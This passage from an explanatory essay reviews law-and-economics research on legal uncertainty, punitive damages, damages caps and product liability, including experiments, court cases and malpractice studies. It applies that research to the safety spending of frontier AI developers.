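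Hoeppner and Lyhs (2016), in *Behavior Under Vague Standards*, tested the theory in the laboratory by varying how unpredictable a legal threshold was. Participants used a slider to choose how far to take an activity, and the screen showed the payoffs for each position in numbers and on a graph. When the threshold was slightly unpredictable, participants overcomplied, holding back more than was socially best. As unpredictability increased, they went further than was best.

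These results match the theory's prediction that a small amount of uncertainty encourages care and a large amount discourages it. But compliant choices became rarer as unpredictability increased, and even minimal unpredictability made individuals' choices so erratic that the standard no longer coordinated them. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the average direction of the effect than about what any one firm would do. Participants also saw a graph of their legal risk, whereas nobody can show a developer its legal risk at each level of safety spending. Baker and Raskolnikov add that the graph was abstract enough to represent any of their four kinds of uncertainty.

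Feldman and Teichman (2009), in *Are All Legal Probabilities Created Equal?*, compared uncertain law with uncertain enforcement. They surveyed several hundred students in Israel and the United States, giving each student one version of a hypothetical scenario. Every version had the same expected penalty, but the uncertainty came from an imprecise law in some and from imperfect enforcement of a clear law in others. Students were less willing to comply when the law was imprecise.

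A firm that only multiplied probabilities by penalties would treat the versions the same way. The difference may arise because an imprecise law lets people tell themselves that what they want to do is legal. If managers reason this way, vague standards would reduce safety spending more than that calculation predicts. But the participants were students describing what they would do. A large developer has lawyers whose job is to challenge such optimistic readings, though some of its lawyers may offer those readings themselves.

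Uncertainty can also change how judges behave. In a laboratory experiment reported in *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (Feess, Schramm and Wohlschlegel, 2014), participants acting as judges received an imperfect signal of whether someone had stolen. They were less likely to punish when the signal was unreliable and the fine was high, and they worried far more about punishing the innocent than about letting the guilty go. This suggests that the size and predictability of liability can interact. If judges hesitate to impose a ruinous award on doubtful evidence, a larger award lowers *q* and loses some of its deterrent effect. However, participants who could steal did so far less often than they would have if they cared only about money, so the experiment doesn't show that high fines backfire overall.

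### The case for vague standards

Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci argue that a vague standard can improve incentives even when the state could announce a precise one. This is a stronger claim than a common defence of vague standards, that precise ones cost too much to write or that legislators can't foresee every situation. Their argument depends on firms having different costs of care.

When the legal standard is clear, a firm that could cheaply take more care has no reason to do so, because meeting the standard already removes its liability. Many firms with higher costs also meet the standard exactly, because that is cheaper for them than risking liability, even though society would be better off if they took less care. In one of Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci's worked examples, every firm whose cost of care is no more than four times the average chooses exactly the required level. When the standard is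 uncertain, firms no longer cluster at one level. Those that can reduce risk cheaply take extra care to protect themselves against liability, while those with high costs take less.

Firms may also judge what is reasonable partly by their own costs. A firm that finds a precaution cheap will tend to assume that others do too, and so expect courts to require it. A firm that finds it expensive will expect a laxer standard. Both expectations move care in the right direction, because firms should take more care when precautions cost them less.

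In Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci's example, a little uncertainty raises the total cost of accidents because most firms overspend. A moderate amount brings the cost down almost to the ideal, and a great deal raises it above what a clear standard would produce. They say the net effect depends on how firms' costs vary, so little can be said about it in general. Their argument applies to frontier AI only if safety costs differ substantially among developers, which seems plausible because a company with an established safety team can probably test a model more cheaply than a newcomer. Developers are less likely to judge the standard by their own costs, because a handful of large companies can study one another's published practices.

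*Behind the Veil of Legal Uncertainty* (Feldman and Lifshitz, 2011) defends vagueness for a different reason. When people know exactly what legal benefit an action will bring, they may act only to get that benefit. For example, an employer might call its workers contractors to avoid employment law. Feldman and Lifshitz asked a representative panel of Israelis how they would hire workers under different legal regimes. The legal benefits of not being an employer influenced respondents less when those benefits were uncertain, especially among respondents with no strong initial preference.

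Hiding the law's consequences is useful where legal incentives distort choices that people would otherwise make well, but it is a drawback for safety spending, where the law is trying to create an incentive. Feldman and Lifshitz themselves acknowledge that it seems to conflict with tort law's aim of guiding behaviour.

### Reasonable care in frontier AI

Courts have decided very few cases on what reasonable care means for a frontier model, so a developer could plausibly expect the standard to fall almost anywhere. Under Calfee and Craswell's condition, uncertainty this wide favours undercompliance, because spending another $20 million on safety does little to change the developer's odds in court.

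Some kinds of spending probably change the odds more than others. A developer could lower its *q* substantially by running a test that all its competitors run, because courts give weight to industry custom. Research into a safeguard that no competitor uses would lower it much less, even if the safeguard prevented more harm. A developer could therefore spend too much on standard, well-documented tests and too little on research.

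Much of the legal doubt about AI, such as whether a developer owes a duty to the victims of a user's crime, has nothing to do with how careful the developer was. A developer found to owe no duty pays no negligence damages, however little it spent on safety. Calfee and Craswell analyse a similar situation, in which a defendant can escape liability because the victim was careless. They show that such a defence can only weaken the incentive to take care, because the defendant's spending doesn't affect whether the defence succeeds.

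In the steep case, if half of all suits failed for reasons unrelated to care, the developer would no longer overspend and would choose the right amount, $50 million. If three quarters failed, it would spend only $20 million. If juries instead blamed the developer after 95% of accidents regardless of its precautions, it would spend $50 million, much as it would under strict liability. Developers might consider such juries unfair, but the juries would harm safety spending less than doctrines that usually let developers escape liability.

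The effect of uncertainty could change as courts decide more cases. If early rulings establish that developers owe a duty of care, fewer suits will fail at the outset. If later rulings narrow the range of plausible standards, developers may go from spending too little to spending somewhat too much, before settling near the standard that emerges. A safe harbour that specified the required safety programme would remove the doubt about how much care is required much sooner. It would also keep many developers' spending at the level legislators had chosen, even if that level was wrong.

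## Punitive damages and awards of unpredictable size

A developer could know exactly how much care the law requires and still have little idea what an accident would cost it in court, mainly because juries have wide discretion in setting punitive damages. A jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages over the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill. The U.S. Supreme Court cut the award to $507.5 million in *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008).

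### The economic case for punitive damages

Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the firm had a significant chance of escaping liability. Total damages should then follow the traditional formula of harm divided by the probability of liability, with punitive damages equal to that total minus compensatory damages.

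Suppose victims could trace an accident to the developer only one time in four. The developer would then pay $2.5 billion per accident on average, instead of $10 billion. Its expected costs would be $45 million if it spent $20 million on safety and $62.5 million if it spent $50 million, so it would spend $20 million. If courts quadrupled total damages to $40 billion, the average payment would return to $10 billion and safety spending to $50 million. (As Calfee and Craswell showed, this formula can overshoot when the chance of escape depends on how careful the firm was.)

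Punitive damages can also distort a developer's decisions when it is certain to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose an accident would be too conspicuous for the developer to escape liability, and a jury would add $40 billion in punitive damages to $10 billion in compensation. Facing liability of five times the harm, the developer would overspend on safety by choosing the $70 million programme. The effect on its decision to release the model would be larger. It would shelve a model that brought in $250 million because its expected costs would be $295 million, even though the total cost to society would be $115 million.

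Polinsky and Shavell note that courts look instead at how reprehensible the conduct was and how wealthy the defendant is. Considering reprehensibility sometimes leads to the same result as their test, since a firm that hides evidence is both more blameworthy and harder to catch, but a defendant's wealth has no such connection to the test. They also doubt that punitive damages punish the right people when the defendant is a company, because shareholders and customers often bear the cost while the responsible employees do not.

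### When the firm can't pay the largest awards

A risk-neutral firm that can pay every possible award cares only about the average award. If a jury is equally likely to award nothing or $20 billion, a developer with at least $20 billion will still spend $50 million on safety.

A developer with only $10 billion will behave differently. Half the time it pays nothing, and the other half it loses its $10 billion and the victims bear the rest, so its average payment is $5 billion. Its expected costs are $70 million if it spends $20 million on safety and $75 million if it spends $50 million, so it spends $20 million. The table extends the comparison to other awards that average $10 billion.

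| Award after an accident | Average payment by a $10bn firm | Its safety spending | Average payment by a $25bn firm | Its safety spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always $10bn | $10bn | $50m | $10bn | $50m |
| $5bn or $15bn, equally likely | $7.5bn | $50m | $10bn | $50m |
| $0 or $20bn, equally likely | $5bn | $20m | $10bn | $50m |
| $100bn one time in ten, otherwise $0 | $1bn | $0 | $2.5bn | $20m |

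The firm pays the award or the ceiling *K*, whichever is smaller. Making awards more variable without changing their average can lower the firm's average payment but never raise it, because the firm saves on the smaller awards and doesn't pay the part of the larger ones above *K*. For a firm with limited assets, unpredictable awards therefore work like a lower cap.

Punitive multipliers have the same problem. A developer with $10 billion that faces a one-in-four chance of a $40 billion award pays $2.5 billion on average, the same as it would without punitive damages, because it can't pay more than it has. It would need at least $24 billion for the multiplier to raise its safety spending to $50 million. This is one reason for proposals to charge AI developers punitive damages after near misses, when they can still pay.

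### Experiments with uncertain penalties

So far the developer has treated an even chance of losing $20 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $10 billion, but many people would consider the gamble worse. In *The Virtues of Uncertainty in Law* (2004), Baker, Harel and Kugler tested whether uncertain penalties deter people more than certain ones with the same average.

In one experiment, 44 students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem made 27 choices each and were paid according to two of them, picked at random. In every round, a student could keep 40 shekels (about $8) or take another 30 and risk a fine. In one round, the student faced a 30% chance of a 50-shekel fine. In other versions of that round, the fine was equally likely to be 40 or 60 shekels, or the chance of detection was equally likely to be 20% or 40%. In the vaguest versions, students knew the two possible values but not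 how likely each was. Taking the extra money was always the better choice on average.

The table shows how often students took it. Each figure is a share of 132 choices because every student faced each combination at three levels of expected gain.

| | Known fine | Two possible fines, equally likely | Two possible fines, odds unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chance of detection | 57% | 40% | 37% |
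| Two possible chances, equally likely | 45% | 33% | 29% |
| Two possible chances, odds unknown | 39% | 33% | 23% |

Uncertainty about either the fine or the chance of detection deterred students, and uncertainty about both deterred them most. Most of the effect came from replacing one known value with two possible ones. Also concealing the odds of each made only a marginally significant further difference.

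One of the three researchers had predicted the opposite. When every option involves a loss, people often prefer to gamble. Many would rather take a 25% chance of losing $20 than lose $5 for certain. By that reasoning, wrongdoers should prefer an uncertain fine. Baker and colleagues suggest that the students instead saw the fine as reducing a likely gain, and people tend to be cautious with gains. The result for detection is harder to reconcile with standard theory, in which even a risk-averse person should treat an even chance of facing a 20% or a 40% risk of being caught as a 30% risk.

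Baker and colleagues suggest that tort reforms that make punitive damages more predictable might weaken deterrence, even if the average award stayed the same.

Ambiguity aversion is the dislike of unknown odds. In Daniel Ellsberg's classic illustration, an urn holds 30 yellow balls and 60 that are either blue or red, in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on yellow than on blue, as if they thought yellow more likely. But they would also rather bet on "blue or red" than on "yellow or red", as if they thought blue more likely than yellow. They choose the bet whose odds they know both times, even though no single set of probabilities fits both choices.

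Later laboratory results are mixed. Feess and colleagues summarise an experiment by DeAngelo and Charness (2012), framed as a decision about speeding, in which uncertainty about the probability of punishment reduced violations. They also cite Friesen (2012), who found that raising the penalty deterred people more than an equivalent increase in the chance of punishment. Friesen's result supports punitive multipliers, which rely on large, infrequent payments.

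In Feess and colleagues' own experiment, however, uncertainty increased theft, probably because it affected honest participants too. Money meant for charity could disappear by chance, so someone who had taken nothing might still be punished, which made honesty less worthwhile. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, students who declined the extra money ran no risk. Unpredictable awards are therefore more likely to encourage care if careful firms can expect to avoid them.

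Neither experiment involved probabilities as low as that of a catastrophe. Baker and colleagues' students faced a chance of detection between 5% and 60%. Predictions from psychology conflict for much rarer events. Baker and colleagues note that people can be especially cautious about a very small chance of a very large loss, which may help explain public concern about nuclear accidents. Viscusi (1998), in *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations*, argues that even large awards won't promote safety if they are rare, just as people took few precautions against HIV when the risk of infection was low.

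Punitive multipliers would be less effective if managers neglected small risks. If the developer has at most a 2% chance of an accident and a one-in-four chance of having to pay when one happens, its chance of paying is at most 0.5%. A manager who treated anything below 1% as zero would spend nothing on safety, however large the multiplier.

### Would a company's board react the same way?

Baker and colleagues warn against generalising from gambles worth a few dollars to large ones. Company decisions also differ because directors deciding on a safety programme mostly risk the shareholders' money, whereas the students paid their own fines. Shareholders who own many companies have little reason to fear one company's bad luck. Managers may still fear for their jobs and reputations, but some will have left before any verdict.

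Companies can also hire lawyers to estimate the odds, so a board may find the law less ambiguous than an individual would. But expertise doesn't necessarily remove ambiguity aversion. Viscusi's *Why There is No Defense of Punitive Damages* (1998) reports his survey of almost a hundred judges, who preferred older products with well-known risks to newer, safer products whose risks were less well established. Insurers, too, tend to charge more when the odds are unclear.

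Suppose a board does dislike ambiguity and plans for the worst award it can imagine. If that award is $20 billion and the developer can pay it, the developer still spends $50 million on safety, because the next safety programme is worth buying only if an accident would cost at least $40 billion. But it now puts the cost of releasing the model at $150 million instead of $100 million, so it would shelve a model that brought in $120 million. This fits Viscusi's observation that firms often respond to unpredictable awards by leaving a market or withholding risky new products.

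Planning for the worst raises safety spending for a developer with only $10 billion. Its board expects to lose all $10 billion after an accident, so it spends $50 million on safety. A risk-neutral board with the same assets, facing an even chance of $0 or $20 billion in liability, would spend $20 million. Ambiguity aversion could cancel out the effect of limited assets. The student experiments suggest this is possible, but they are weak evidence that boards behave this way.

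### How predictable jury awards are

*The Predictability of Punitive Damages* (Eisenberg et al., 1997) studied just under 3,000 trials in 75 counties. When juries awarded punitive damages, the amount tended to rise with the compensatory award. The legal philosopher David Luban summarised the relationship in a formula: punitive damages equal the compensatory award raised to the power 0.782, multiplied by 8.117. By this formula, a plaintiff who received $1 million in compensation would get about $400,000 more in punitive damages.

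Viscusi objects that this formula describes a tendency but doesn't show how far actual awards stray from it. The statistical model explained only 12% of the variation in whether juries awarded punitive damages. It explained 46% to 47% of the variation in their size, but on a logarithmic scale, where a $1 million award looks only twice as large as a $1,000 one. It also relied on the compensatory award, which a firm doesn't know when it chooses its safety measures. Only about 17% of the trials concerned product liability, medical malpractice or toxic substances, the areas that worried Viscusi most.

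Awards this unpredictable can still deter a risk-neutral firm that can pay them, although Viscusi concludes otherwise. If juries add punitive damages after one accident in twenty, chosen at random, then preventing an accident still saves the firm, on average, a twentieth of the average punitive award. Randomness does remove any extra incentive to avoid outrageous conduct, because careful and reckless firms face the same odds of punitive damages once an accident has happened.

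Experiments with mock jurors suggest that much of the variation in awards comes from having to name a sum of money. In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (1998), Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein found that people largely agreed about how outrageous a company's behaviour was and how severely to punish it, but differed widely on the dollar amount. In *Deliberating About Dollars* (2000), the same researchers found that group discussion didn't remove this variation, and that mock juries tended to settle on higher awards than their median member had favoured beforehand.

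Jurors may also punish companies for analysing risks. Viscusi imagines a firm that could spend $10,000 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of a $3 billion loss. The expected loss is $3,000, so the precaution isn't worth its cost. But after an accident, a jury may compare $10,000 with $3 billion and conclude that the firm was reckless. His *Punitive Damages: How Jurors Fail to Promote Efficiency* reports experiments in which mock jurors punished companies for balancing risk against cost, and the size of their awards depended on how the analysis was presented at trial.

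An AI developer that had rejected the $70 million safety programme after a careful calculation could face the same reaction. To avoid such a verdict, it might buy the programme or, as with negligence suits, avoid putting its analysis in writing.

### Why the Supreme Court limits the ratio

The Supreme Court has tried to make punitive damages more predictable by tying them to compensatory damages. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), an insurer refused to settle claims against one of its customers, assured him that he wasn't liable and lost at trial. The customer sued the insurer and was awarded $1 million in compensatory damages and $145 million in punitive damages.

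Utah's highest court defended the punitive award partly on the ground that the insurer's secrecy meant it would be punished in at most one of every 50,000 cases. Economists make the same argument for multiplying damages when wrongdoers often escape punishment. Taken literally, it would justify damages of $50 billion for a $1 million harm.

The Supreme Court held that the $145 million award violated due process, which entitles a defendant to fair notice of how severe a penalty might be. It said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. The limit may be lower when compensatory damages are substantial.

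In the Exxon case, the U.S. Supreme Court found that the typical punitive award was modest, citing studies that put the median ratio of punitive to compensatory damages below one to one. The Court saw the problem as the "stark unpredictability" of awards, because a few were far larger than the rest. It reasoned that a penalty should be predictable enough for even a "bad man", who cares only about the consequences for himself, to know what he risks. It rejected a fixed dollar limit because there is no standard injury on which to base one. Instead, it limited punitive damages in maritime cases like this one to the amount of compensatory damages.

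Limiting the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages makes awards more predictable but leaves total liability open-ended, because the permitted award grows with the harm. It also limits how far punitive damages can make up for accidents that escape liability. At a ratio of one to one, total damages are at most twice the harm, which covers the full shortfall only if the firm pays for at least half of the accidents it causes. At nine to one, total damages can reach ten times the harm, which is enough if the firm pays for at least one accident in ten.

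A one-to-one limit on punitive damages allows total damages of $20 billion. A developer that pays only one time in four then pays $5 billion on average, and it spends $20 million on safety. A ratio of 1.4 to one would be enough to raise that spending to $50 million. Compensation of $10 billion is substantial, though, so courts might well keep the ratio close to one to one.

The Exxon Valdez spill was easy to detect, and Exxon admitted negligence. By Polinsky and Shavell's test, there was little reason to add punitive damages for deterrence, so the Court's limit weakened deterrence less than it would in a case of hidden harm. Sharkey (2013) writes in *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages* that the Court has moved away from economic deterrence and towards retribution as the purpose of punitive damages, but that states retain some freedom to make deterrence the goal of their own law.

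### States without punitive damages

If punitive damages make companies safer, states that don't allow them should have more accidents. Viscusi compared the four states that don't (Michigan, Nebraska, New Hampshire and Washington) with the rest of the country. From 1988 to 1992, the four states had 10.1 toxic chemical accidents per 100,000 people, compared with about 13.5 elsewhere, and 31.0 accidental deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 35.1. Neither difference was statistically significant, but both were the opposite of what we would expect if punitive damages deterred accidents.

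In both groups, 36% of facilities also reported reducing their toxic discharges. Liability insurance premiums and deaths from medical mishaps didn't differ significantly either. Adjusting for differences such as income and industry didn't change the overall conclusion. Viscusi recommended abolishing punitive damages against companies in environmental and safety cases. He disclosed that Exxon, which was then fighting the $5 billion award, had helped fund the research.

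Eisenberg's *Measuring the Deterrent Effect of Punitive Damages* (1998) and Luban's *A Flawed Case Against Punitive Damages* (1998) were critical replies in the same volume of the *Georgetown Law Journal*. Luban argued that retribution matters as much as deterrence, so punitive damages could be justified even if they prevented no accidents. He also suggested that national companies may follow the same safety practices everywhere. If so, punitive damages in 46 states would protect people in the other four, and a comparison between states would miss the benefit.

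Viscusi answered that he had chosen mostly local risks, such as chemical spills and medical mishaps, for this reason. He pointed out that other state policies do produce measurable differences, and that workers' compensation reduces deaths on the job by about a third. His reply weakens Luban's objection but doesn't fully answer it, because a chemical company with plants in several states may still write a single safety manual.

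Viscusi acknowledged that his comparison can't prove the effect is zero. Only four states lack punitive damages, and total accidental deaths include many that no company could have prevented. The comparison also can't show whether any weakness in deterrence comes from the unpredictability of awards or their size. In the trials that Eisenberg and colleagues studied, juries in each county awarded punitive damages in at most 27% of the cases plaintiffs won, and the typical punitive award was smaller than the compensation. Even perfectly predictable punitive damages might therefore have added too little to most firms' expected liability to measurably change a state's accident rate.

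## Evidence from damages caps and product lawsuits

Viscusi compared states that allow punitive damages with states that don't, so other lasting differences between the two groups could have hidden an effect. A stronger test follows the same states before and after a change in the law and compares them with states whose law stayed the same. Many such tests are possible in medical malpractice because state legislatures have repeatedly rewritten the rules for these suits. Researchers have mostly studied caps on damages for pain and suffering, also called noneconomic damages.

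### Childbirth

Currie and MacLeod (2006), in *First Do No Harm?*, used a 10% sample of US birth records from 1989 to 2001, covering states that changed their tort laws in those years. They compared births in the same county before and after each change, controlling for each state's trend. Most of the laws applied to all kinds of injuries, and state courts struck down several as unconstitutional, so trends in childbirth are unlikely to have caused the changes.

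Capping noneconomic damages and limiting joint and several liability had opposite effects. Joint and several liability lets a victim collect the whole award from any one of the parties at fault. Under the reforms that Currie and MacLeod counted, a defendant could owe the whole award only if it was at least 50% to blame.

| Outcome | After a cap on noneconomic damages | After a limit on joint and several liability |
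|---|---|---|
| Caesarean sections | Up about 5% | Down about 7% |
| Preventable complications | Up about 6% | Down about 13% |
| Complications doctors can't prevent, such as breech birth | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| Babies with poor health scores at birth | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

The cap did not reduce caesareans, although many people assume that doctors perform them because they fear lawsuits. Doctors earn roughly twice as much for a caesarean as for a normal delivery, and Currie and MacLeod argue that the threat of a lawsuit had deterred some of them from unnecessary operations. They think the second reform improved care because it tied what doctors paid more closely to their own mistakes. Under the old rule, a hospital might pay for a doctor's error, and a doctor for a nurse's.

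The result for joint liability and complications is more reliable than the result for noneconomic caps, because it appears whether the researchers examine that reform alone or with the others. The estimates for caps depend on including the other reforms. States often adopted both reforms together, so their effects may have offset each other, or the data may not be sufficient to separate them.

Later studies have produced conflicting results on caesareans. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, reviewed more than 100 results with funding from the Kentucky Hospital Association. By their count, ten findings on caesareans and similar procedures show that a tort reform reduced use, ten show that it increased use and thirty show no detectable effect. The results for limits on joint liability are more consistent. Six show that the limits improved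 the quality of obstetric care, three show no effect and none show harm.

An AI accident could also involve several parties, such as the developer, the company that built a product on its model and the user. Limiting joint liability would give each party more reason to prevent its own mistakes, but victims wouldn't be fully compensated whenever one party couldn't pay its share.

### Injuries in hospitals

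*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that preventable injuries in hospitals became more common after states capped noneconomic damages. The study covered 31 states from 1999 to 2010, five of which (Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas) adopted caps between 2003 and 2005. Four chose limits between $250,000 and $500,000, and Florida set higher ones. *The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses* (Needleman, 2022) describes the study in detail and argues for raising or removing California's cap.

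Zabinski and Black compared 22 measures of patient safety in these five states with those in the other 26. Each kind of injury is rare, so they pooled the measures to make a general decline in safety easier to detect. Injuries rose by about 16% in the states with caps, while malpractice payouts per doctor fell by about 31%.

An earlier draft estimated the rise at 10% to 15%, according to Engstrom's review, *Big Data and Deterrence* (2015). Safety declined gradually, and deaths did not measurably increase. Zabinski and Black concluded that the extra mistakes were usually not serious enough to kill. They acknowledged that hospital billing records miss some injuries and that another change in health care could have caused the decline. The second possibility is hard to rule out because only five states adopted caps, all within about two years.

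Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, used similar measures of safety, with data from a national survey of hospital discharges, but found no evidence that caps reduced quality. They also studied states that changed the legal standard of care, where courts stopped judging doctors by local customs and began judging them by national standards. Quality improved where the new standard demanded more. According to Courtemanche and Garuccio, the improvement appeared in areas where care had been poor, with no detectable effect where it was already good.

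The negligence model predicts this pattern. A higher standard gives only doctors who fall below it a reason to improve. A cap doesn't change the standard, and meeting it may remain worthwhile even when the potential payment falls by a third. However, Frakes and Jena found no evidence that quality fell where the legal standard became less strict, so doctors apparently don't aim only for the legal minimum.

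### Why the effects of caps are hard to detect

Doctors rarely pay malpractice awards themselves, because claims seldom exceed their insurance cover. Currie and MacLeod note that insurers set premiums by specialty and area, so a careless doctor pays no more than a careful one. But a lawsuit still takes up a doctor's time, causes stress and harms their reputation, and any settlement payment is recorded in a federal database that hospitals can search. A cap therefore affects doctors mainly by making patients less likely to sue.

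Caps also leave much of the typical award unchanged. Suppose a patient loses $400,000 in wages and medical bills, and a jury adds $600,000 for pain and suffering. A $250,000 cap on pain-and-suffering damages reduces the award from $1 million to $650,000. If the jury had added only $200,000, the cap would not have reduced the award.

Engstrom reports that only about 2% of patients injured by negligence sue, so even if every claim succeeded, the expected payment for the $1 million injury would be $20,000 without the cap and $13,000 with it. Hospitals have more control over safety systems than individual doctors do, but Mello, Yoon, Brennan and colleagues found in *Who Pays for Medical Errors?* that hospitals bore only 22% of the expenses resulting from the 465 injuries they examined.

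Studies of caps therefore measure what happens when a weak incentive becomes somewhat weaker. A small effect in these studies doesn't imply that making a firm pay for all the harm it caused would also have a small effect.

Most of the wider literature finds no effect. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello et al., 2020) reviewed 37 studies of whether a greater risk of liability goes with better care. Of 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no evidence of a link and five found limited evidence. None of the seven studies of avoidable hospital admissions and readmissions found a link. Results were more mixed for measures such as patient safety events and patient satisfaction, where five of 12 studies found a significant link in some of their analyses.

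These counts may understate the effect. Sage and Underhill (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, object that the review combined subtle legal reforms with quite different measures of liability, such as insurance premiums, which may have biased it towards finding no effect. They add that doctors often don't know the law and don't respond to real differences in it. Needleman points out that all but one of the tort reform studies had estimates consistent with worse care under lower liability, even where those estimates weren't statistically significant. Courtemanche and Garuccio also caution that a study may find no effect because its estimates are too imprecise, though they conclude that caps generally don't harm patients.

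The military provides a more extreme test, because active-duty patients treated on a base can't sue for malpractice. Courtemanche and Garuccio summarise two studies by Frakes and Gruber, which found that this immunity reduced diagnostic testing and increased caesareans but had no detectable effect on birth outcomes. Doctors have professional and moral reasons to protect their patients, which may matter more than the threat of a lawsuit. These studies don't show whether AI companies have equally strong reasons to protect strangers.

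The evidence as a whole suggests that moderate caps have little effect on serious medical harm. They may allow more minor injuries, but the evidence for this comes largely from Zabinski and Black's study of five states.

### Small aircraft

Liability for small private planes changed far more than liability for doctors. People injured in a crash could sue the manufacturer decades after the plane left the factory. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) reports that manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and that this reduced sales of new planes by 90%.

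Pilots kept flying their old planes instead. Nelson and Drews estimate that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices for factory-built planes also encouraged people to buy homebuilt ones, which have more accidents and deaths. If something besides liability reduced sales, such as competition from the many used planes, liability caused only part of this harm.

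In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which ended product liability claims against the manufacturers of small planes once a plane was 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the age limit to estimate that the loss of liability reduced the probability of an accident by about 13.6%. They attribute most of the decline to modest changes in how much people flew and what kind of flying they did. Owners also retired older planes.

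This is an example of moral hazard, in which people take less care because someone else will bear the loss. Once owners and pilots could no longer count on compensation from the manufacturer, they had more reason to avoid a crash. Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a summary by Tabarrok, explains that the law isolates their response because manufacturers had built these planes many years earlier and no longer controlled them, so the law couldn't affect their design. The study therefore can't show whether liability leads manufacturers to build safer planes.

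Something similar could happen with AI when the user controls much of the risk. A company that uses an AI agent to run its accounts might supervise it less closely if the developer had to pay for every error. The argument is weaker for a catastrophe that mostly harms bystanders, because they have no control over how the system is used.

### Accidental deaths across states

In *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, Rubin and Shepherd estimate that the tort reforms states adopted between 1981 and 2000 prevented about 24,000 accidental deaths, not counting deaths on the road. Caps on noneconomic damages, limits on product liability and a higher standard of proof for punitive damages were each associated with fewer deaths. Rubin and Shepherd suggest that lower liability costs make medicines, safety equipment and medical services cheaper, so people buy more of them. People may also take more care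 if they expect less compensation after an accident.

The same researchers found the opposite overall result for road deaths. *Tort Reform and Motor Vehicle Deaths* (Rubin and Shepherd, 2006) estimates that tort reforms caused about 7,500 additional deaths between 1980 and 2000. A higher standard of proof for punitive damages was associated with fewer deaths in other accidents but more on the road. Reforms that reduced awards when victims had other sources of compensation, such as their own insurance, were associated with fewer road deaths but more deaths in other accidents.

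Drivers' insurance might explain some of these differences, but the reversals make it less likely that either total measures the effect of liability alone. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes limits on lawsuits, called a draft of the first study "junk science" in *New Report Claiming Connection Between Cutting Legal Rights and Accidental Deaths* (2005). A later study by Sloan and Shadle, which Courtemanche and Garuccio cite, also found fewer non-motor-vehicle accidental deaths after caps. That supports the direction of the result, but not the figure of 24,000. Neither of Rubin and Shepherd's totals measures what companies spent on safety.

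### Products that liability keeps off the market

A firm can respond to liability by making its product safer or by not selling it. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) found signs of both responses among manufacturers. Higher expected liability costs were associated with more product innovation when those costs were low or moderate, but with less when they were very high. At the average liability cost in the sample, liability raised research spending relative to firm size by 15%.

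The effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, as we would expect if firms were redesigning products to make them safer. But research spending measures safety only indirectly, since a new product can be more useful without being less dangerous.

Liability can reduce innovation by firms that aren't its main target, as it did with medical implants. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, studied a surge in liability risk for companies that supplied polymers, the plastics and similar materials used in implants. Some suppliers stopped selling to implant makers. Innovation in implants fell sharply compared with other technologies, while the suppliers' patenting of polymers did not change significantly.

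Suppose a supplier makes a profit of $1 on the material in each implant and sells enough for 100,000 implants a year. Defending a single lawsuit, even successfully, could cost more than the $100,000 it earns from implants in a year. The supplier can stop selling to implant makers and keep selling the same material to other industries, but an implant maker may have no substitute. A frontier developer that sells access to its models across many industries could similarly refuse customers in medicine or other fields where lawsuits are common.

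More recent work finds a narrower effect. Galasso and Luo (2026), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, combined records of lawsuits against leading medical device companies with data on their new products. After lawsuits over a type of device, both the companies sued and their competitors introduced fewer new products of that type. Galasso and Luo found no such decline for other types of device and no slowdown in patenting. The companies seem to have avoided the types of product that attracted lawsuits while continuing to invest in research.

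Doctors also respond to liability by changing where they work. Courtemanche and Garuccio conclude that caps on noneconomic damages increase the number of doctors in some places. One study they cite found that the number of doctors rose in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits but not in low-risk specialties, which makes it more likely that the caps caused the increase.

The effect of withdrawal on safety depends on what people use instead. When the Texas bonding rule drove out small drillers, larger firms with better records replaced most of their production. In aviation, people replaced new planes with older and homebuilt ones, which were more dangerous. If liability leads a careful AI developer to withdraw a model, the result could be safer if its users stop using AI for that purpose, or more dangerous if they switch to a less careful competitor.

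### Vaccines

People can die when a product that prevents harm leaves the market, even if nothing more dangerous replaces it. In the early 1980s, parents filed many lawsuits claiming that the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough had injured their children. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), two of the three American manufacturers left the market, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

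Congress responded in 1986 with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026), people who believe a vaccine injured them file a claim against the government, without having to prove fault. They generally can't sue the manufacturer until they have gone through this process. American Action Forum's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* describes a table that lists the covered vaccines and their associated injuries. If a listed injury appears within the specified time, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it.

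A tax on vaccines pays for the compensation (Reiss, 2026, *Vaccine injury compensation program*). The rate is 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. A manufacturer can therefore predict the charge almost exactly, and the total grows only with the number of doses sold.

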